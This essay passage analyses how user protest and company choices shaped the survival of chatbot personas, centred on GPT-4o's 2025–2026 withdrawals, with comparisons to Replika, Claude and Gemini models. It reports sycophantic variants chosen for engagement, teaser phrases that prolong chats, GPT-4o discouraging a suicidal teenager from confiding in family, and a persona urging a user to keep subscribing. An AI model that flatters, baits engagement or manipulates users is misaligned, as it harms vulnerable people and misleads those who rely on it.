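| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversations |

This looks like a company aiming at a certain level of warmth and correcting itself when it misses. Stabilising selection by users could produce a similar pattern, but the change from "more conversational" to "more measured" took only 19 days, which suggests that people at OpenAI were making the corrections.

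The teaser-style phrases, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…", are the most interesting entry for an evolutionary account. They invite the user to send another message, and a specification probably wouldn't ask for them. A trait that prolongs conversations may have become common without anybody intending it, until OpenAI reduced it. Unconscious selection should produce this pattern, but the release notes don't explain where the phrases came from.

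HH's responses had also done too much to keep conversations going. GPT-5.3 might have inherited the habit, or training on users' reactions might have produced it separately in each model. Biologists call the second possibility convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins, for example, independently evolved similar shapes because both swim fast. For the same reason, resemblance between two chatbots under the same commercial pressure is poor evidence of descent.

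OpenAI also gave users more control over tone. GPT-5 already had presets called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and GPT-5.1 added Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* interprets this as OpenAI trying to replace old models with settings. With presets, a warm tone can survive among the users who want it without becoming the default for everyone else.

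OpenAI planned personality presets before the August protests. In spring 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* promised a choice of default personalities, on the grounds that one personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. The protests may have made OpenAI hurry or add a friendlier option.

### Retirement from the app

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. GPT-5 was due to leave on the same day. OpenAI said that subscribers' feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with improvements to personality, creative work and customisation. It said it was retiring GPT-4o because these improvements were in place and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

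The 0.1 per cent figure would have been higher if everyone had been able to choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, and the figure appears to be a share of all users. If one user in twenty paid, that would be 2 per cent of those with access. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o from a menu, while newer models were the default. Even so, the share is small, and OpenAI could reasonably conclude that most subscribers were content with other models.

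Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025 was about 800,000 people. The number who chose GPT-4o on any one day was probably lower, since not all weekly users use ChatGPT every day.

### The versions that remained in the API

After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the app, several versions remained available to developers. Their shutdown dates come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and two copies of its *Deprecations* list, one from August 2026 and the other from November.

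| Version or place | Shutdown |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary use | 13 February 2026 |
| API, "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| API, version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

OpenAI had used the API version chatgpt-4o-latest to give developers the GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, including the March 2025 update. OpenAI shut it down four days after the app's version. The dated text versions that remained were all from 2024, so anyone who used the API after February 2026 to keep talking to the GPT-4o they knew from the summer of 2025 was using an older version.

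By late November 2026, two text versions of GPT-4o were still available. OpenAI announced their shutdown on 14 October, giving three months' notice, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. A thread on OpenAI's forum complaining about the short notice had no replies by 23 November. Developers' fine-tuned versions of these models will shut down on the same day. In some cases, developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

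Some users want OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. OpenAI has published weights before, releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b two days before it launched GPT-5. Publishing GPT-4o's weights would make its retirement almost meaningless, since OpenAI could no longer stop people from using it. This loss of control is also the main argument against publishing them, because OpenAI could not later correct a model that it considers too flattering, or watch for users in distress.

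### What counted against GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when the most serious reports of harm appeared. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by late November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

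The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often the persona caused a crisis, because with so many users, some would have had one anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't measure how many of those cases the chatbot caused either, but it shows how many vulnerable people a small change in its manner can reach.

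The measure by which HH had won was also questionable. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. Either way, a variant that brings people back more often isn't necessarily doing them good.

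VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports some critics' view that the model had become so good at catering to people that they fought its retirement, and that their campaign was itself evidence of the problem. The critics may be right, but the campaign alone can't establish that, because people also protest when a company discontinues something that was good for them.

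It is unclear how much any of this contributed to the retirement. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits, and the company kept offering GPT-4o to subscribers for about six months after the Raine family sued, and to developers for longer. A simpler explanation is that, as eWeek points out, every extra model needs support, testing and safety monitoring, and takes computing capacity from models that more people use.

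The lifespans of other models also suggest that OpenAI retired GPT-4o as a matter of routine. GPT-4o lasted about 21 months in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 lasted six and GPT-5.1, one of the models that feedback from GPT-4o's users had supposedly shaped, lasted only four. o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI promoted for coding, mathematics and science, lasted about 16 months. If OpenAI had been removing warm personas in particular, GPT-4o should not have outlived so many other models. The protests probably account for GPT-4o's last six months.

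### Whether its traits survived

OpenAI stopped serving this snapshot of GPT-4o, but its traits could still reach later models through users' feedback, the old training recipe and the old weights, which OpenAI presumably had. ChatGPT's voice and image features also used models with a base similar to GPT-4o's, though OpenAI describes these as different from the model it was retiring.

Newer models could also inherit some of GPT-4o's manner from existing conversations, which OpenAI moved to them when it retired GPT-4o. A model that continues a conversation reads the earlier messages and may imitate them. The influence would be limited to that user and would end when they started a new conversation, unless ChatGPT's memory carried some of it over.

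OpenAI's lists of recommended replacements show developers which model to use next. They don't record which models went into making the replacement, so they aren't a family tree. The company recommended GPT-5.1's chat version in place of chatgpt-4o-latest, and GPT-6 Luna in place of the last two dated versions of GPT-4o. It also recommends GPT-6 Luna to users of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini.

Measurements of the traits themselves would be better evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford, which found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and giving specific advice, but could not detect harmful patterns over long conversations. MIT researchers also found GPT-5 significantly improved in simulated mental health crises, though it still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. These results suggest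 that OpenAI removed some of what was dangerous about GPT-4o. However, they don't measure ordinary warmth or flattery, and they cover GPT-5, not the successor that OpenAI made warmer.

OpenAI has described the later models' accuracy much more precisely than their tone. When it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Luna for free users in August 2026, it reported that answers with a factual error were about 62 per cent less common on an internal test, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Its release notes describe tone with phrases such as "more conversational" and "more natural", so readers can't tell from them whether GPT-5.5 was warmer than GPT-4o.

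In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one user objected to losing GPT-5.1 because it had a "proven assistant behavior that newer models have not fully preserved". If that is right, even the traits that OpenAI rebuilt in response to GPT-4o's users didn't pass reliably to the next models. But this is one person's opinion, and people who miss a model are likely to notice what its successor lacks.

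Outsiders have also lost most of their chances to measure the models in this lineage. OpenAI removed the chat versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from its API in July 2026 and scheduled those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 for removal in August. Together with chatgpt-4o-latest, these were the closest matches to the models people had used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Sol became the chat model for ChatGPT's paid plans on 7 October, and GPT-6 Luna began reaching free users the next day. Unless OpenAI runs the comparison itself, anyone comparing these new models with the GPT-4o of 2025 has to rely on saved conversations.

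### Evolution or product design

These events can be read as evolution or as ordinary product design. In the evolutionary reading, users' choices affected which models OpenAI kept, and those models made later ones more like themselves. In the product-design reading, OpenAI gave later models traits that users asked for, much as a carmaker might bring back buttons after drivers complain about a touchscreen. The new car can have buttons without sharing any parts with the old one.

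Both readings explain why GPT-5.1 was warmer than GPT-5, but they make different predictions about traits that nobody asked for. If GPT-4o passed on its character through data or weights, its successors should also have some of its unremarkable habits, such as a favourite way of opening a story or a tendency to group points in threes. Under the design reading, the successors should resemble GPT-4o in warmth, creativity and other traits users mentioned, but no more than another company's model would if it were built to address the same complaints.

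The readings also differ on what would have happened if a curt variant of GPT-4o had won in spring 2025 and users had been equally fond of it. If later models inherited from whichever variant users kept, GPT-5.1 should then have been curter. But if OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer simply because people found GPT-5 too formal, it would have done so anyway. OpenAI's statement that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" its successors supports the first reading, although a company retiring a popular product has an obvious reason to say this. Even if the statement is true, the influence may have come only through what those users wrote, not through GPT-4o's outputs or weights.

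The speed of personality changes also favours design over selection as an explanation. A chosen variant's traits can be inherited only when a developer builds the next variant, but OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer eight days after launch and changed GPT-5.2's personality by editing the system prompt. It could reverse such changes just as quickly. The Model Spec is further evidence of deliberate control. Most recently, in August 2026, OpenAI used it to clarify how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Agreeing with a false premise is one of the most common forms of sycophancy.

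The evolutionary reading works better for the spring of 2025. OpenAI made many variants, preferred the one that brought people back, and got a trait that its specification discouraged. Selection, with help from training on users' ratings, explains both HH's flattery and why the flattering GG stayed in service for another hundred days. The designers' wish for a warm chatbot doesn't explain either. There isn't good evidence that either variant then made its successors more flattering.

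Design is the simpler explanation for the warmer models after August 2025, and the evolutionary reading adds little unless traits that users hadn't requested also came back. To check, researchers could use saved conversations to list GPT-4o's traits that appear neither in OpenAI's descriptions nor in users' complaints. Judges who don't know which model wrote each reply would then count these traits in replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 as launched, GPT-5.1 and a rival's model instructed to be warm. If GPT-5.1 showed more of them than both GPT-5 and the rival, it had probably inherited something from GPT-4o besides warmth. If it showed no more than they did, OpenAI had probably copied only what users asked for.

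## User protest as a selecting force: several personas compared

The protests over GPT-4o probably kept it in ChatGPT for an extra six months. If protest often has this effect, personas with loud defenders should last longer than equally useful ones that few people defend. GPT-4o alone is weak evidence for this pattern, because its users protested most in February 2026, when they failed to save it.

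### Who protested over GPT-4o

Lai collected English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all and coded them for the ten kinds of complaint they found. About 13 per cent of posts mentioned depending on GPT-4o for work, 27 per cent expressed an emotional tie to it, and 6 per cent did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the codes.

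Lai also looked for what turned private disappointment into a campaign about users' rights. She used a program to search the posts for phrases about losing a choice and phrases about rights, consent or having a say. Rights came up in 28 per cent of the posts that mentioned losing a choice and 15 per cent of the others. Most of the difference came from 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which mentioned rights. Expressions of grief or attachment were also somewhat more common in posts that mentioned losing a choice (19 per cent compared with 13), but that difference could be due to chance. Lai presents the link with rights as an association, not proof that losing the choice caused the protest. Part of the link may be a matter of vocabulary, because saying that a company forced a change on you is already close to complaining about your rights.

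Everyone in the sample had used a protest hashtag, so the study can't show how many users missed GPT-4o or how the protesters differed from other users. OpenAI had restored the model to subscribers by 9 August, so many of the posts came too late to influence that decision.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the hashtag over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a relationship, 31 per cent the way it talked and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 2.3 per cent of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts. The checks on its sorting are still preliminary and so far cover only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts.

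A petition to save GPT-4o had more than 22,000 signatures by 18 February 2026, according to Gizmochina's *Over 22000 sign petition to save GPT-4o as OpenAI retires popular model* (2026). Based on OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent, at most 800,000 people were still using the model each day. If the number was that high, the signatures equalled about 3 per cent of it, and the accounts in Wu's study less than 1 per cent. Active protesters may have been a small minority even among people who still chose GPT-4o.

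Chinese users also organised. Ynetnews' *Users mourn as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* describes Esther Yan, a screenwriter who held a virtual wedding with a GPT-4o character in 2024 and later led a group of hundreds trying to save the model. Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, quotes users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, who cried for a day or lost their appetite after the first withdrawal. One comment on the platform, which said that religion used to bear the suffering people now bring to AI, received over 16,000 likes. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes similar comments in Japanese. These sources show that the grief was not confined to English speakers, but the likes don't show how many people asked OpenAI to keep the model.

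The campaign's own numbers are larger and harder to check. In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) claimed over a million posts, more than 1,300 personal testimonies and a survey with 645 respondents. It reported that 100 per cent of respondents who had tried GPT-5.2 said it didn't meet their accessibility needs. That unanimity suggests that people who were content with GPT-5.2 rarely answered the survey.

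The document also analyses what appear to be the same 61,846 posts that Wu studied. It counts 4,951 that cited a trusted relationship, while Wu counts 8,403 in the nearest category. But as shares of the posts that gave reasons, the two figures are almost the same, at 36 and 37 per cent, so the shares seem more dependable than the counts.

An earlier press release from the #keep4o Community (2026) wrongly claimed that Lai had established a "neurological" form of bereavement and proved the revolt mathematically predictable. Lai analysed the wording of posts, and she calls the result for the 31 strongly worded ones suggestive.

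### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people more willing to stay and try to change things.

The amount of protest over a change can give a very different impression from the number of users who leave. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million subscribers. When the company retires a persona, 20,000 people sign a petition and 2,000 subscribers cancel, or 0.02 per cent. Later the company makes the chatbot slower, and 100,000 subscribers cancel, fifty times as many, but they don't complain and no newspaper reports a protest.

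People are more likely to complain when leaving is difficult. Lai found that many protesters thought of their companion as existing only on GPT-4o. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A user like this cannot move the relationship to another model, so complaining is the only option left. The Standard's *Shifting social dynamics* describes a blogger who did move to a companion running on Google's Gemini, because GPT had become "too eager to please". Another user tried Gemini and gave up, explaining, "He's good, but he's not him."

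Outcry may have little effect on which personas survive if the most attached users are also the least able to leave, because a company may then lose little money by ignoring them. The campaign tried to increase that loss by threatening a mass cancellation on 13 February 2026. Gizmochina reported that some subscribers threatened to cancel and a few already had, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others did.

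Sixth Tone describes a Chinese user who held a funeral for her GPT-4o husband on the day OpenAI retired the model. She had wanted to cancel her subscription, but GPT-4o had asked her to think of the new model as "our child", and she subscribed to GPT-5.2. She would therefore appear in OpenAI's retention figures as a retained customer, even though a study of protest would classify her as a mourner.

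Outcry can also hurt the persona it is meant to protect. Fortune reported that during a live podcast in February, a host told Altman thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving. Altman replied that relationships with chatbots were "something now we got to worry about more". He may have seen the protests as a reason to retire GPT-4o rather than to keep it.

User outcry does not always favour the same trait either. In April 2025 it helped to remove the flattering HH, but in August it brought back GG, which was also flattering. A company that followed the loudest complaints would have reversed its direction on flattery within four months.

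### Models withdrawn on the same day

OpenAI withdrew several models when it launched GPT-5, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). GPT-4o drew by far the most complaints Willison saw. This is close to a natural experiment, because the company, the date and the replacement were the same for all three.

Outcry did not decide which personas survived, since GPT-4o drew the most and did not last longest. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 also returned for at least some subscribers. GPT-4.1 left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o in February 2026, and OpenAI set GPT-4.5's retirement for 27 June, more than four months later.

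The protests may still have mattered. Many people were complaining about losing the choice of model, and OpenAI could have responded by restoring several models at once. In that case, the outcry over GPT-4o would also have kept models that drew less protest available for longer, so the protests would have had a real effect but selected only very weakly among models.

GPT-4.5's final retirement seems to have drawn much less protest than GPT-4o's. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* predicted that some users would take it badly but mentioned no petition or organised campaign. Only paying subscribers could use GPT-4.5 by then, so fewer people could miss it. GPT-4o had been the default for over a year, so it would have had many more defenders even if users grew attached to both models at the same rate.

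### Replika, Claude and Gemini

Protesters had their clearest success before GPT-4o existed. In February 2023, the company Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion app Replika. Research cited by Lai found that users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed. In March, Luka let users switch back to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before February.

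This protest brought back the trait that users were defending, but only for people who had lost it. Because the restored version is closed to newcomers, it can only lose users over time. Like the shrinking populations discussed earlier, it can persist for a while without spreading.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to paying users of the Claude app and, by request, to developers. No known protest on the scale of #keep4o preceded this decision. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* mentions the model's emotional sensitivity, playfulness, fondness for philosophical monologues and value to researchers, and says that many people inside and outside the company loved it. User affection therefore contributed to the decision, but employees who liked the model may have mattered as much as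 customers did.

Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for at least three months, after the model expressed an interest in writing outside conversations with users. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. The published essays could enter later training data, which makes them another possible route of influence.

Anthropic has not promised to treat other models the same way. In 2025, *A letter to Kyle Fish on the retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet*, published on the forum LessWrong, appealed to an Anthropic employee about that model, but the company retired it in July as planned.

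Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more defenders. According to IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition*, some described it as a replacement for companions they had lost, including GPT-4o. In one petition, *Stop Killing Claude*, users complained of getting only six days' notice before the model was removed from the Claude app. In another, users asked Anthropic to make the model permanently available and not to retire it before 29 September 2026, the earliest date Anthropic had given. On 30 September, Anthropic gave developers two months' notice.

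The #Keep4o Community says that Anthropic delayed Sonnet 4.5's retirement because of user demand, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. The model will have been in the API for about 14 months, compared with 12 or 13 for Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. A difference of a month or two is too small to show whether user demand caused a delay.

Some protests are very small, such as one over Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a post titled *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user of Google's developer forum asked Google to keep the model for its reasoning, creative depth and way of interacting. The post compared the model's situation with GPT-4o's. One person replied, suggesting Google's feedback form.

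The table compares these cases with two models that had no known campaign. It lists GPT-4o's two withdrawals separately because their outcomes differed.

| Persona | Trait defended | Threat | Protest | Outcome | Trait in successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Erotic role-play | Removed, February 2023 | Widespread distress; no reliable count | Returned to existing users in March | Initially withheld from new users |
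| GPT-4o | Warmth, creativity | Withdrawn, August 2025 | Thousands of posts | Restored to subscribers | OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer |
| GPT-4o | Warmth, creativity | Retired from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Over 22,000 signatures | Retired | OpenAI says yes; campaigners disagree |
| Claude Opus 3 | Playfulness, sensitivity | Retired, January 2026 | Known affection; no count | Kept for paying users | Not measured |
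| GPT-4.5 | Unclear | Retired from ChatGPT, June 2026 | No known large campaign | Retired | Not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning, creative depth | Users feared retirement, 2026 | Forum appeals; no count | Unclear | Not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Companionship | API retirement set for November 2026 | At least two petitions | No reprieve in the API | Not measured |
| Claude Haiku 3 | None known | Retired, April 2026 | None known | Retired | Not measured |
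| o4-mini | None known | Retired from ChatGPT, February 2026 | None known | Retired | Not measured |

The last column is the weakest. Even for GPT-4o, people disagree about whether its successors lack the trait users wanted back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, tested the complaint that the newer ones are colder and found, as its title says, that empathy had not changed. If that is correct, users were either missing something other than empathy or judging empathy by signs the assessment didn't capture, such as enthusiasm or familiar phrases. A company that responded to the outcry by increasing empathy might preserve the wrong trait.

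Most retired models would never appear in a table like this. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 19 versions retired between November 2024 and August 2026, and Opus 3 is the only one Anthropic is known to have kept for subscribers. The list doesn't record protests, so some of the others may have had defenders whom hardly anyone noticed. Haiku 3, a small, cheap model released in the same month as Opus 3, stayed in ordinary API service three and a half months longer, so low running costs may sometimes protect a model better than users' affection does.

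### Keeping every model's weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that see significant internal use after it was made. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

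If survival means that a model's file still exists, Anthropic's promise to preserve the files of its released models removes selection between them. Each has a fitness of 1, however warm or popular it was. In the Price equation, the covariance between a trait and fitness is zero when fitness is the same for every model. As long as Anthropic keeps its promise, user protest can't affect which of these files survive.

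Selection can still act on which models people can use. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, but describes storing the weights as a small, low-cost step. A model in storage produces no new conversations and can't become anyone's default. The weights of Opus 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet are both preserved, but only Opus 3 is still available to subscribers.

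Models can also differ in how much they shape later ones. A company might train its next model on conversations from one archived persona and leave another untouched for decades. The promise doesn't clearly cover candidates that Anthropic rejects before release, so variants that lose in a test could still disappear completely.

The archive makes retirement reversible. A persona could return after ten years, much as botanists can grow a plant from a seed bank after it has vanished from the wild. This matters more if characters are hard to recreate. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports an OpenAI developer's explanation that a model's personality shifts with every training run because of random factors. On that view, OpenAI couldn't reproduce GPT-4o's exact character by repeating its training, and anyone who wanted that character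 would need the original weights.

Anthropic's interviews with models before retirement could also come to affect which personas survive. The company records any preferences a model expresses about the development of future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. After a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, it adopted a standard interview procedure and published advice for users who were losing a model, both of which Sonnet 3.6 had asked for. These were minor requests, but if Anthropic began to follow retired models' preferences about their successors' characters, a persona could gain fitness without any users defending it.

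### What so few cases can support

Protest can bring a persona back. OpenAI cited feedback from subscribers when it explained why it restored GPT-4o, and Luka restored the old Replika to the users who had lost it. It is much less certain whether protest usually works. Of the three best-known large protests, two succeeded at least partly and one failed. If these were independent cases drawn at random, the true success rate could be from about 9 to 99 per cent.

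The cases compared here are not a random sample, and they influenced each other. People remember GPT-4o and Replika partly because the companies gave in to protests. If twenty small campaigns had failed for each one that succeeded, the famous cases would look the same. Protesters also learn from each other. Some of Sonnet 4.5's defenders had already lost GPT-4o, and the appeal for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited #Keep4o. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 may have encouraged people to protest the following February, which would help explain how a larger protest could have less effect.

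A proper test needs a list of every model version that the main chatbot companies have offered, including those that drew no protest. Researchers would start with all models in service, because a company that expects an outcry may quietly keep a model and never announce its retirement. For each model, they would record its number of users, running cost, age and safety problems, and whether a better replacement existed. They would then measure protest in the week after any retirement announcement, as posts or signatures per thousand users, so that a former default model didn't seem to inspire more attachment just because it had more users.

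The study would measure how long each model stayed available past its announced retirement date and how much of its character appeared in its successors, with raters scoring saved conversations blind. If protest predicts survival, adding it to the other information should improve forecasts for models left out of the original analysis. If usage and cost predict survival equally well without it, protest is probably just a sign that a model is popular. Companies hold most of the necessary figures, but few publish them.

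A company could measure exit more directly by withdrawing a persona from a random group of its users a month before withdrawing it from the rest. With 100,000 subscribers in each group and a monthly cancellation rate of about 5 per cent, chance would typically produce a difference of 0.1 percentage points, so an increase of half a point would be easy to detect. The company could also check whether the people who cancelled were the ones who had complained, which no study of public posts can establish.
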